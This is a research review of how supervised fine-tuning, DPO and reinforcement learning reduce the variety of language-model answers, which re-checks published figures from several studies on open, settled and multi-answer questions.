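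Another measure, the inference score, uses a classifier that estimates the probability that one text implies another and the probability that it contradicts it. For each pair of responses, the researchers subtract the probability of contradiction from that of implication in each direction and average the two results. The inference score is 1 minus the mean of these averages over all pairs. It is 0 if all the responses imply one another, 1 if they are unrelated, and above 1 if contradiction outweighs implication. Because the classifier was trained on single sentences, the researchers compare the first sentence of one response with the first sentence of the other, the second with the second, and so on.

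The table gives the change in the embedding score at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's score, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variation retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

In both lines that had SFT, most of the loss came before preference training. DPO accounts for about a third of the total loss in the Instruct line and very little in the Think line.

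These figures don't show what DPO would do on its own, because it always came after SFT. The Think model had 38 percent of the base model's variation left when DPO began, and DPO removed about a tenth of that. The Instruct model had 62 percent left, and DPO removed more than a third of that.

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between the lines to their training data, since examples from only two models teach a narrow range of answers. But the developers started the Instruct line's SFT from the Think line's SFT checkpoint, not from the base model. That checkpoint had already lost 62 percent of its variation, and it regained 24 points when trained on broader examples, so SFT can restore variation as well as remove it.

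This shared history also means the two lines are not independent tests, and their DPO data differed too. The evidence is consistent with data mattering as much as the training method, but the researchers did not test this by changing only the data.

The RL-Zero models kept most of the base model's variation, but their responses were not much better than the base model's. On PRISM, a language model judge preferred their responses to the base model's in 52 to 63 percent of comparisons. It preferred the final Instruct model's responses to the base model's in 91 percent and the final Think model's in 94 percent. Some of the variation the RL-Zero models kept therefore probably comes from poor answers.

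This line of work also doesn't show what RLHF would do to a base model. In the mathematics and code versions, every correct answer earns the same reward, whereas a reward model trained on people's preferences would score some correct answers higher than others.

Reasoning before answering could itself have narrowed the Think line's answers, so the researchers also had these models answer without reasoning. The final model's embedding score rose only from 0.091 to 0.102 on PRISM and from 0.051 to 0.052 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers conclude that removing the reasoning did not restore variation on any task.

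The paper's figures for summaries contradict that conclusion. On one summarisation task, the score doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353, although the judge rated the summaries much lower. The conclusion holds for mathematics and conversations about values, where the narrowing seems to come from what the model learned rather than from the reasoning step.

### Mathematics, values and misconceptions

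The changes differ greatly between tasks, which the averages don't show. The next table gives them for three tasks, again as percentages of the base model's embedding score.

| Task | Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variation retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Think | −64 | −6 | 0 | 30% |
| GSM8K | Instruct | −39 | +21 | −37 | 45% |
| PRISM | Think | −75 | −3 | +1 | 22% |
| PRISM | Instruct | −65 | −11 | −1 | 22% |
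| TruthfulQA | Think | −66 | −13 | 0 | 21% |
| TruthfulQA | Instruct | −8 | −48 | −12 | 33% |

SFT caused most of the loss of variation on PRISM, the closest of the three datasets to open questions, in both lines. DPO had its largest effect on TruthfulQA in the Instruct line, and in the same line it increased variation on GSM8K. The effect of preference training thus depends on both the task and the starting model.

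The paper lists TruthfulQA under reasoning in its task descriptions, but in the results it groups TruthfulQA with PRISM and treats the loss of variation on both as a loss of perspectives. This is misleading because TruthfulQA's questions, such as what happens if someone eats watermelon seeds, have settled answers. Less variation in the responses does no harm if the remaining ones are correct.

On TruthfulQA, the answers became more uniform without becoming more accurate. The base model's first response was correct on 10.0 percent of the questions, compared with 8.6 percent for the final Think model and 8.1 percent for the final Instruct model. In 16 attempts, the base model gave at least one correct answer on 28.5 percent of the questions, while the final Think and Instruct models did so on 19.3 and 19.6 percent. The marking was probably strict, since all 13 models scored very low, but it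 was the same for every model.

The inference score gives a different picture of which task narrowed most.

| Task | Embedding score: base | Think | Instruct | Inference score: base | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.172 | 0.051 | 0.078 | 1.08 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| PRISM | 0.408 | 0.091 | 0.090 | 1.09 | 1.04 | 0.95 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.353 | 0.075 | 0.115 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

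Measured by the embedding score, the base model's responses varied more than twice as much on PRISM as on GSM8K, while the final Instruct model's responses varied by nearly the same amount on both. This suggests that training removed most of the difference between the two kinds of question. Measured by the inference score, responses became less varied to a far greater degree in mathematics than on PRISM, and the Think model's responses to TruthfulQA did not become less varied.

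The inference score seems more relevant to contested questions because it measures whether responses disagree. But it matches sentences by position, so it can find contradictions between responses that contain the same views. For example, if one response gives the case for banning cars and then the case against, and another gives them in reverse order, the matched sentences would contradict each other. Karouzos and colleagues say they can't tell whether the contradictions in the Think model's responses come from real differences in stance or from incoherence.

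A third measure, which counts distinct word sequences across the 16 responses, moved in the opposite direction. On PRISM it rose from 0.24 for the base model to 0.74 for the final Think model and 0.70 for the final Instruct model. Wording alone would therefore suggest that training increased variation. However, the score also drops when a base model repeats itself within a response.

### Fewer errors or fewer correct answers

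A model that stops making mistakes will vary less, even if its correct answers are as varied as before. To separate this effect from a loss of variety among correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks with automatic checks and calculated the embedding score over all 16 responses and then over only the correct ones. For example, if the score falls by 0.20 over all responses and by 0.15 over correct ones, three quarters of the loss comes from correct answers becoming less varied and the rest from removing errors.

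They report that narrowing among correct answers makes up 83.4 percent of the loss on IFEval, which tests whether a response follows checkable instructions about its form. The figure is 57 to 64 percent for mathematics, 38 percent for MBPP (a set of short programming problems), and less than 10 percent for another programming test.

The published figure of 38 percent for MBPP is doubtful. According to the averages in the same paper, the base model scored 0.291 over all responses and 0.196 over correct ones, while the final Instruct model scored 0.069 and 0.058. The score therefore fell by 0.222 over all responses and by 0.138 over correct ones, which is 62 percent of the overall drop. The same calculation gives 65 percent for the Think model. The 38 percent may be the share due to removing errors, or the researchers may have averaged differently.

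The score for correct responses also has a selection problem, because it can be calculated only for questions that a model answered correctly at least twice. A weak base model is therefore scored mostly on easier questions, while a trained model is also scored on harder ones.

Even so, the method helps settle a disagreement about whether the lost variation was worth having. Lake and colleagues argued that it was mostly unhelpful. In these tests, that was largely true of one programming task but not of IFEval. The method works only where a program can recognise a correct answer, so it can't be used on open questions. PRISM has no answer key, so the researchers could not split its 78 percent loss into useful and unhelpful variation.

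### Ten answers with one meaning

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, attributes uniform responses to DPO rather than SFT. The evidence comes mainly from TruthfulQA and models stored at reduced numerical precision. Liu compares checkpoints from two training sequences. The first goes from the base model Mistral 7B through an SFT version to Zephyr, which adds DPO. The second goes from a Llama 3.1 base model through SFT to Tülu 3, which adds DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

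For each of 200 questions, Liu sampled ten responses and sorted them into groups meant to represent distinct answers. Two responses go in the same group if they share enough of their two-letter sequences, or if a chain of similar responses connects them. The table gives the share of questions for which all ten responses fell into one group, and the average number of groups.

| Stage | Zephyr chain: one group | Zephyr chain: average groups | Tülu 3 chain: one group | Tülu 3 chain: average groups |
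|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.0% | 9.28 | 0.0% | 9.46 |
| SFT | 1.5% | 8.63 | 0.0% | 9.02 |
| Final | 4.0% | 8.01 | 0.5% | 9.31 |

The argument that DPO is responsible depends on the rise from 1.5 to 4.0 percent, or from three questions to eight. The average number of groups fell by about the same amount at SFT (0.65) as at DPO (0.62), which suggests that both stages contributed in Zephyr. In the Tülu 3 chain, SFT reduced the number of groups and the later stages restored most of them, so the final model does not differ significantly from the base model.

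Liu also measured token entropy, or how spread out the model's probabilities for the next token are, in the Zephyr chain. The average was 1.175 for the base model, 1.055 after SFT and 0.776 after DPO, so DPO accounts for about 70 percent of the fall. This is the strongest evidence in the paper that DPO had the larger effect, although the calculation includes only the ten most likely tokens at each step.

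The share of questions with a single group was 0.5 percent for Tülu 3, 1.0 percent for Mistral 7B Instruct, 5.5 percent for a small Llama 3.2 model and 28.5 percent for Qwen3 14B. Qwen3's base model had a rate of 1.0 percent, so its later training must have caused most of the increase. This is the largest effect in the study, but the stage that caused it is unknown because Qwen3's developers have not published an SFT checkpoint.

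Training recipes probably explain part of the difference between models. Zephyr was trained on a single preference dataset, while Tülu 3 used curated data from several domains with a correction for length. Both used a penalty strength (β) of 0.1, so that setting doesn't obviously explain the gap. The models also differ in size and base training, and no comparison changes only one of these factors.

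The method of grouping matters at least as much. Across 200 questions, letter sequences put all of Qwen3's responses in one group for 28.5 percent of questions, compared with 9 percent for the largest of three inference classifiers. Embeddings gave much higher rates. Mistral 7B Instruct's rate was 1.0 percent with letter sequences, but 78 percent with embeddings on a set of 50 questions. Embeddings can group responses that share a topic but make different claims, while letter sequences can separate responses that say the same thing in different words.

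The length limit also has a large effect. When Liu capped Qwen3's responses at 40 tokens, they formed a single group for 32 percent of 50 questions, compared with only 8 percent at 200 tokens. Responses averaged 27 words at the 40-token limit, so a two-sided answer could easily be cut off before reaching the second side. Some of the measured uniformity may therefore only be uniformity in how answers begin.

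One of the checks on the grouping method also looks wrong. Requiring responses to be more similar to share a group should reduce the number of questions whose responses all fall into one group, but Liu reports that the share of such questions rose from 28 to 55 percent as the required similarity rose from 0.3 to 0.5. The difference between Qwen3 and its base model is large enough to hold despite such problems, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

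### The branching factor

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, turn token entropy into a number that is easier to interpret. For a prompt x, they define the branching factor as

B(x) = exp( H(x) / N )

where H(x) is the total entropy of the model's possible responses and N is their length in tokens. A branching factor of 4 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it chose among four equally likely tokens at every step. By this formula, Zephyr's entropies correspond to about 3.2 options for the base model, 2.9 after SFT and 2.2 after DPO.

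In tests that included multiple-choice questions, news writing and stories, Llama base models usually had a branching factor two to five times as high as their chat versions. The gap was widest at the beginning of a response, where the branching factor could fall from about 12 in the base model to 1.2 in the chat version. The chat versions' additional training affected the branching factor more than the model's size, its generation or the amount of information in the prompt.

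The branching factor usually falls as a response gets longer, in both base models and assistants. An assistant could therefore have a lower average branching factor just because it writes longer responses. Length can't explain the large gap at the start of responses, so that gap is better evidence that training has an effect.

Yang and colleagues compared training stages on a story-writing task. In the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an earlier model in the Olmo family, SFT reduced the branching factor by 42.3 percent and DPO by 20.5 percent. In the 13-billion-parameter version, DPO had the larger effect, reducing it by 25.6 percent, compared with 14.9 percent for SFT.

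They also tested a separate set of checkpoints that share an SFT stage but use different methods of preference training, including PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm often used in RLHF. The branching factor fell from 4.05 to 2.35 at SFT, then to 2.17 with either DPO or PPO. SFT therefore caused about 90 percent of the fall, and the choice between DPO and PPO made no visible difference. Iterative DPO, which collects new preference judgements on responses from the updated model, kept more of the variation.

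Small differences in the branching factor compound over a response. Over ten tokens, a factor of 4.05 corresponds to about 1.2 million equally likely continuations, 2.35 to about 5,100, and 2.17 to about 2,300. Even the modest drop from 2.35 to 2.17 from preference training would more than halve the number of likely ten-token sequences.

Another experiment suggests how SFT could have such a large effect. Llama 3 70B, a base model, wrote most of each response, but a much smaller assistant model supplied the next word whenever the base model's prediction was uncertain. Most of these interventions came near the beginning. The base model's branching factor then dropped, so a few words in an assistant's style were enough to make the response more predictable.

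The same mechanism could affect how many views a response presents. A response that opens with "There are strong arguments on both sides" is likely to go on to present two sides, so training that changes only the opening could change the rest of the response. This would fit Lake and colleagues' finding that a prompt can move a base model towards two-sided answers. Yang and colleagues did not test such openings or count the views that followed them.

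### Attribution and the number of views

Preference training usually adds to a loss of variation in responses that SFT has already begun, and how much it adds depends on the data and on how much variation is left. SFT caused more of the loss in both Olmo 3 lines, the smaller OLMo 2 model and the pipeline with PPO. DPO caused more of it in the larger OLMo 2 model, and more of the drop in Zephyr's token entropy. The checkpoints therefore don't support the claim that preference training is the main cause of uniform responses.

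Training with verifiable rewards has no consistent effect either. On average, this stage slightly increased variation in Olmo 3's Think line and slightly reduced it in the Instruct line, but on GSM8K it removed 37 percent of the base model's variation from the Instruct line. This stage may do more than DPO to make an assistant give one firm answer to a mathematics problem.

Successive checkpoints share all earlier training, so comparing them shows at which stage variation falls. Each stage also brings new data, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the training method from that of the data. A cleaner test would run DPO on several datasets starting from one SFT model, then run DPO on the same dataset starting from several SFT models.

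Neither the embedding score nor the branching factor measures how many views a response contains. When Olmo 3's embedding score on PRISM falls from 0.41 to 0.09, the 16 responses may have converged on the same survey of positions or on the same opinion. The branching factor treats a choice between two synonyms the same as a choice between yes and no. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that they can detect a narrower set of responses without knowing which perspectives have disappeared.

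Olmo 3 is well suited to filling this gap because its developers have released both the checkpoints and the training data. Researchers could label each response "yes", "no" or "both" after every training stage, as Lake and colleagues did. A jump in "both" after SFT would suggest that the example answers caused it, while a jump after DPO would suggest that the preference pairs did. Researchers could then check how often the example answers and preferred responses present more than one side. Labeling answers to TruthfulQA in the same way would show whether the model had also begun to present settled questions as disputed.

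## Repeated answers compared by type of question

Counting a model's different answers requires a rule for when two responses differ, and a rule that suits one kind of question can fail on another. For example, two proofs of the same result are different answers for someone learning methods of proof, but not for someone who only wants the result. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) therefore set a separate rule for each of eight kinds of request in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*. They gave the same models settled, multi-answer and open questions, so the results can be compared directly across these types.

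### Eight kinds of request

The table runs roughly from requests whose answers anyone can check to requests whose answers nobody can.

| Kind of request | Example | What counts as a different response | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | What is the largest Spanish-speaking country? | A different answer (none wanted) | 53 |
| Several correct answers | Name one Spanish-speaking country | A different correct answer | 16 |
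| Random choice | Roll a make-believe six-sided die | A different option | 14 |
| Problem with one solution | How many divisors does 196 have? | A different method with the same result | 55 |
| Practical or design problem | Design a room for comfort and low energy use | A different solution or method | 50 |
| Encyclopedic question | Why is Isaac Newton famous? | A different factual perspective | 23 |
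| Creative writing | Tell me a riddle | A different tone, genre, theme or structure | 45 |
| Advice or opinion | What is a good Mother's Day gift? | A different view | 88 |

The first two rows are this report's settled and multi-answer questions, and the last makes up a large part of its open questions. Encyclopedic questions are the hardest to place. Reference works agree on what Newton did, but responses can differ in which achievements they stress, and it isn't obvious when a change of emphasis becomes a new perspective.

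### What people count as a different answer

To check these definitions against human judgement, Jain and colleagues had 22 professional annotators label 105 pairs of GPT-4o responses as the same or different. Each kind of request had 15 pairs, except mathematical problems, which the researchers dropped because several annotators couldn't follow them. Half the annotators judged whether a user would find the two responses meaningfully different, and the other half applied the definition for that kind of request. The two groups' majority verdicts had a correlation of 0.90, so the definitions come close to what people already mean by a different answer.

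The next table shows how well automatic measures matched the first group's verdicts. The compression measure is how much a file-compression program can shrink the two responses together. The NoveltyBench classifier comes from a benchmark of prompts with many good answers, and predicts whether someone who has read one response would benefit from reading the other.

| Measure | All pairs | One correct answer | Several correct answers | Advice or opinion |
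|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Embeddings | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Compression | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| NoveltyBench classifier | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o with the definitions | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with the definitions | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with the definitions | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

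Embeddings did well on advice and poorly on settled questions, where changing one name gives a different answer in a nearly identical sentence. This gives some support for using embedding scores as evidence about conversations on values, and less for using them as evidence about factual questions.

Each of the perfect correlations comes from only 15 pairs, so they are less impressive than they look. All the annotators had also seen a labelled example of every kind of request during training, so even the "unguided" group had some guidance. The researchers had picked examples on which the three judging models agreed with them. On creative writing, where the annotators agreed with one another least, the judges' correlations were between 0.67 and 0.87.

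### Five models and two kinds of instruction

For the main test, Jain and colleagues sampled five responses to each of the 344 prompts from each of five assistants. The three judging models grouped equivalent responses, and the researchers counted the groups. Scores range from 1, when all five responses are equivalent, to 5, when all of them differ. These are the averages for plain repeated sampling at a temperature of 1.

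| Model | One correct answer | Several correct answers | Advice or opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.11 | 1.50 | 1.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.28 | 1.19 | 1.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.55 | 1.81 | 1.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1.45 | 2.38 | 1.75 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 3.68 | 2.69 | 1.52 |

Users should want each model's lowest number to be in the first column, but four of the five models have their highest number there. GPT-4o gave a larger number of different answers to questions with one correct answer than to requests for advice.

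The choice of questions explains much of this. Fifty of the 53 settled questions come from SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions chosen because leading models got them wrong. GPT-4o answered about 36 percent of them correctly, so much of its variation probably comes from guessing. Asked for the capital of France, it would presumably say Paris every time. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may guess less often.

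The low scores for advice don't show whether a model repeated a survey of views or a single verdict. In one example, the researchers asked whether cities should prioritise cars or public transport. GPT-4o wrote "Cities should prioritize public transit to promote sustainability" in three of its five responses, and Claude and Gemini also took that side by default. Lake and colleagues found that Llama 2 Chat usually gave both sides of contested questions. The transport question was hand-picked and the responses were short, so the example doesn't show how common repeated verdicts are.

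The researchers then compared two ways of asking for variety. The general way is to ask "Can you generate a different response?" after each response, or to request five different responses at once. In the fitted way, the model first sorts the prompt into one of the eight kinds and then gets an instruction written for that kind. For example, the model is told to vary only the wording when the question is settled, and to give a different viewpoint each time when the prompt asks for advice. The table shows the results when the models wrote their responses one after another.

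| Model and instruction | One correct answer | Several correct answers | Advice or opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, general | 2.19 | 4.94 | 2.84 |
| GPT-4o, fitted | 1.06 | 5.00 | 3.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, general | 1.60 | 5.00 | 2.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, fitted | 1.08 | 5.00 | 4.11 |

When asked in general terms for variety, GPT-4o averaged 1.94 different answers to questions that have only one answer when it wrote all five responses at once. Claude and Gemini stayed between 1.15 and 1.60, so Jain and colleagues' report that such requests produce about two answers describes only GPT-4o. GPT-4o had also averaged 2.11 answers without being asked for variety, so the general request didn't cause the extra answers.

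Under the fitted instruction, GPT-4o repeated a single answer across its responses, but it could see its earlier responses and was told to keep the answer the same. Five people who asked separately could still get five different answers. The consistent answers were also no more accurate. GPT-4o got 28 percent of the SimpleQA questions right when it wrote five responses at once under the fitted instruction, compared with 36 percent under plain sampling. The standard errors were about 6 points, so the drop could be due to chance.

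The method also depends on the model recognising the type of question. The three commercial models agreed with the human classification on 82 to 86 percent of prompts, but Llama agreed on only 56 percent and Mistral on 46 percent. A small model that mistakes a settled question for a request for opinions would receive the wrong instruction.

The researchers measured quality with a checklist for each prompt and concluded that the added variety reduced quality only slightly. On encyclopedic questions, however, GPT-4o's average fell considerably, from 4.41 out of 5 under plain sampling to 3.39 when it wrote five fitted responses at once. Some of this drop may be due to length, since the five responses had to share the space normally available to one. But asking for different perspectives on a factual subject may also lead a model to use less important facts, because a fifth account of why Newton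 is famous has to include something the first four left out.

### The range of answers that a question allows

GPT-4o's scores contain two opposite errors, with too many answers to settled questions and too few to multi-answer ones. Yu, Jabbar and colleagues (2025), in *Generation Space Size*, treat both as cases of one problem. They define a model's generation space as the set of outputs with distinct meanings that it could give to a prompt, and compare its size with that of the set of correct outputs:

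size of the model's range = size of the correct range + error

The error is positive when the model's range of possible answers includes some that the question doesn't allow, which leads to invented facts. It is negative when that range leaves out acceptable answers, as when the model writes much the same poem each time.

Nobody can observe a model's full range of answers directly, or count the correct answers to most open questions. The researchers therefore use 9,300 pairs of prompts in which one clearly allows more answers than the other. "Name a land animal" allows more than "What is the fastest land animal?", and "Write an email" more than "Write an email to Dan". A measure's score is the share of pairs in which it gives the broader prompt the higher value, so guessing would score about 0.5.

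The best measures were versions of EigenScore, a method first proposed for detecting invented facts. It converts ten sampled responses into vectors and takes the log determinant of their covariance matrix, which is larger when the responses vary in more directions. One version takes the vectors from the model's internal activations, and another takes them from a separate embedding model. The table compares these versions with perplexity, which measures how improbable a response is under the model that generated it.

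| Model | EigenScore, internal | EigenScore, separate embeddings | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B Instruct | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.48 |

Even the best combination put a quarter of the pairs in the wrong order. Larger models did not do better, and the smallest Qwen3 beat the largest on seven of the eight measures. Each model also had its own weak points. Llama did well when one prompt excluded what the other asked for, but poorly on random choices from a list. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 did well on random choices and poorly on factual questions.

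A low score is hard to interpret because either the measure or the model's range of answers could be wrong. Yu and colleagues choose the best measure by assuming that the models' ranges are roughly right, then use that measure to find out which models' ranges are wrong. The test also checks only the order within a pair, so a model that offered five animals as the fastest and twenty as land animals would pass, although four of the five would be wrong. Because all five models were already assistants, the results can't show whether preference training made the errors larger or smaller.

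Another experiment is more relevant to a model's choice of format. The researchers took 1,740 prompts that other researchers had sorted by whether they were ambiguous enough to need clarification. In all five models, the version of EigenScore with separate embeddings was higher on average for the ambiguous prompts. The spread of a model's responses therefore gives some indication of whether a request has more than one reading, even when no single response mentions the ambiguity.

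### Describing a range and sampling from it

A model may also repeat one answer even when it can identify the right range. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, gave GPT-4o explicit proportions to follow. Told to answer A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent, it answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the proportions, it switched to B. Told to say 1 half the time and 5 half the time, it always said 1. It had evidently processed the instruction, since it never gave the excluded numbers in between, but it gave only the single most likely answer instead of the requested mixture.

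Raising the temperature can't fix this repetition. For some of these prompts, the log-probabilities of the top two answers differed by more than 14, which makes the first answer over a million times as likely as the second. A 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17, but the highest available setting was 2. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o chose 42 in 78 percent of calls. When 42 was forbidden, it chose 37 in 52 percent of calls.

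Jang and colleagues measure the error with total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of proportions. Always answering A when the target is 70% A and 30% B gives (0.3 + 0.3)/2, or 0.3. Over five targets, eight ways of requesting one answer per call had average distances between 0.43 and 0.52, even when the prompt named the bias or gave a procedure for drawing at random. The distance was 0.03 when GPT-4o instead stated the probabilities or wrote a list of draws in one response.

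The model could easily state the probabilities because the prompt supplied them. The list is more informative because it shows that a model can spread its answers correctly within one response but fail to do so across separate responses. This is also the difference between Overton pluralism, which concerns the range of answers within a single response, and distributional pluralism, which concerns how often each answer appears across many responses.

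Survey questions are a harder test because the model has to supply the proportions itself. The researchers used 100 questions from OpinionQA, a dataset built from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. The usual way to simulate a survey is to have the model answer each question as 100 different people, each described by race, sex, age, education, income and party. The combined answers had an average distance of 0.46 from the real results. Asking the model once for the distribution of American opinion reduced the average distance to 0.22. On the 25 questions where the model's descriptions of opinion were least accurate, they were still closer to the real results than the simulated answers were, at 0.34 compared with 0.49.

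In a smaller test with 50 repeated calls for each combination of simulated person and question, 57 percent of combinations produced the same answer every time. Although most real people would also repeat themselves, this is a fault because the six attributes that define each simulated person describe a large group whose members disagree. A chatbot user who wants to know what people think would therefore do better to ask what proportion of people hold each view than to ask the same question repeatedly.

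Jang and colleagues also compared base models with the assistants built from them, which is their main evidence about training. The average distance rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral 7B, and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5 7B. All three base models also failed on both uneven five-way targets. Mistral's developers describe its training as SFT without RLHF, so preference training can't be necessary for the effect.

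In the OLMo 2 family, the distance was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. SFT and DPO each added about 0.09, though here too DPO came only after SFT. But additional training does not always increase the distance. A version of Qwen2.5 trained on trillions of additional tokens, but not trained to follow instructions, had a distance of 0.17, slightly better than its base model's.

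### Further preference training of an assistant

Training runs that Jain and colleagues report in their appendix seem to contradict this. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with either DPO or group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that rewards a response for scoring above the average of other responses to the same prompt. Both methods used the same reward model and ran for 1,000 steps, with prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, or from UltraFeedback. The researchers conclude that meaningful variation did not collapse and sometimes increased.

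The next table gives the number of distinct responses out of five, with GPT-4o as the only judge. The last row shows results for a modified form of GRPO discussed below.

| Model | One correct answer | Several correct answers | Practical problems | Encyclopedic | Creative writing | Advice or opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 1.45 | 2.31 | 2.68 | 2.00 | 2.51 | 1.78 |
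| GRPO, WildChat | 4.00 | 2.69 | 1.16 | 1.04 | 1.67 | 1.36 |
| GRPO, UltraFeedback | 3.94 | 2.75 | 1.50 | 1.83 | 2.58 | 1.51 |
| GRPO rewarding variety, WildChat | 3.89 | 2.25 | 4.46 | 4.00 | 4.36 | 3.32 |

Saying that GRPO on WildChat "did not collapse" is generous. The number of distinct responses held up fairly well when averaged across kinds of request, but it fell in all four of the more open categories. On encyclopedic questions, the model had almost no variation left. On settled questions, the number of distinct answers rose from about one and a half to four. These changes are nearly the opposite of fitting variation to the question.

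The DPO results support the conclusion more strongly. On WildChat, with a penalty strength (β) of 0.1 and a sampling temperature of 0.5, the count rose from 1.91 to 2.71 for creative writing but only from 1.19 to 1.43 for settled questions. The count for advice hardly changed, at 1.43 compared with 1.47. With a weaker penalty of 0.01 and a temperature of 1, the count rose to about 2.2 for advice, but to about 3.4 for settled questions. On UltraFeedback prompts, DPO reduced the count for problem-solving to nearly one method across five responses. The choice of prompts and penalty seems to matter at least as much as the choice of algorithm.

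These runs don't overturn the findings of collapse, because most of it may have happened before they began. The model was already an assistant, and its advice already averaged fewer than two views across five responses. In Olmo 3, most of the collapse happened during SFT, before any preference training. The measures also differ, since token entropy also reflects changes in wording. Still, the runs show that further preference training doesn't necessarily narrow an assistant's answers to every kind of question.

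The increase on settled questions may have occurred because the trained models learned to guess instead of admitting ignorance. The original Llama model got only about 3 percent of the SimpleQA questions right, though Jain and colleagues give no accuracy figures for the trained models. Five admissions of ignorance would presumably count as one answer, while five different wrong guesses would count as five. Training with a reward model that can't check facts could have encouraged this guessing. This explanation is a conjecture, and testing it would require labeling the responses.

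For the last row of the table, the researchers used DARLING, which multiplies a response's reward by how much the response differs from the others. They had GPT-4o judge the differences by the rule for each kind of request, and reversed the adjustment for settled questions so that agreement earned a higher reward. The number of views on advice was nearly double the original model's, but settled questions still had 3.89 different answers, because rewarding agreement couldn't supply facts the model didn't know.

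### Multi-answer questions as the test case

Counting distinct responses to an open question doesn't show how many views each response contains. A multi-answer question such as "Name one Spanish-speaking country" avoids this problem because each response should contain one country, so counting the different responses also counts the different answers. The question also lacks the controversy that might make an assistant cautious.

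Lack of knowledge doesn't explain the repetition either. GPT-4o gave an average of 1.5 different answers when asked the same question five times, and almost five when asked for a different answer each time. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* used 23 questions with fixed lists of answers, such as the countries of North America. When asked to list as many answers as possible, the best of 18 models covered 96.9 percent of the correct ones, and a model picked at random for each question covered 92.7 percent. On open-ended prompts from real users, the best model reached only 23.8 percent of the maximum score, but that maximum assumes fifty different answers of perfect quality, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

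Assistants therefore repeat one correct answer even though they can give most of the others. The closest before-and-after evidence comes from the test in which Jang and colleagues asked models to pick each of the numbers 1 to 5 equally often. Post-training raised the distance from an even distribution from 0.11 to 0.45 for Llama, from 0.15 to 0.40 for Mistral and from 0.18 to 0.80 for Qwen2.5, which is the score of a model that always picks the same number. Choosing a number on instruction is more artificial than naming a country, but in both cases no answer is better than another.

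It is less clear whether preference judgements cause this narrowing. Typicality bias would make them favour the most familiar answer, yet the number of answers to multi-answer questions rose slightly in the GRPO runs, from 2.31 to about 2.7. With 16 prompts and a standard error of about 0.3, this is not a reliable change in either direction.

In one example from the same study, the reward model used in these runs gave different scores to two equally correct answers. For the request to list an African capital, it scored "Cairo is the capital city of Egypt" at −0.20 and the equivalent sentence about Addis Ababa at 0.12. By the optimum formula, this difference of 0.32 would multiply the odds of Addis Ababa over Cairo by about 25 at β = 0.1, and by more than 10¹³⁰ at the 0.001 used for GRPO. The higher score went to what is probably the less familiar city. If such arbitrary differences are common,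 preference training could make a model repeat one correct answer even if no rater preferred it.

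## Where released assistants choose a format that does not fit the question

Most users ask a question once and read one response, so the format has to fit the first time. An assistant can fail by committing to one answer when the question allows several, or by hedging when the answer is settled or widely agreed on.

### Guessing what the user meant

Nobody can answer "Of which tribe was this chief?" without knowing who the chief is. An assistant could ask which chief is meant, give the tribes of several well-known chiefs, or name one tribe and say which chief it has assumed. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested how assistants respond to such questions. They took 142 factual questions on subjects including general knowledge, geography, medicine and common misconceptions, and removed the main reference from each. The example above originally asked about Geronimo.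 Both versions of each question kept the same answer key, so differences in difficulty between questions don't affect the comparison.

Five models with public parameters answered each version once: Nemotron 3 Super, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Two of the researchers coded each response as correct, wrong or an abstention, which covers refusals and requests for clarification. They also coded its wording as hedged ("I think", "might"), assertive ("definitely") or qualified, which covers both words like "likely" and plain statements with no marker.

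| | Complete question | Reference removed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Wrong answer | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Clarification request or refusal | 1.7% | 33.7% |
| Wrong, as a share of attempted answers | 39.1% | 52.0% |
| Hedged, as a share of wrong answers | 22.3% | 27.3% |
| Hedged, as a share of correct answers | 8.2% | 16.4% |

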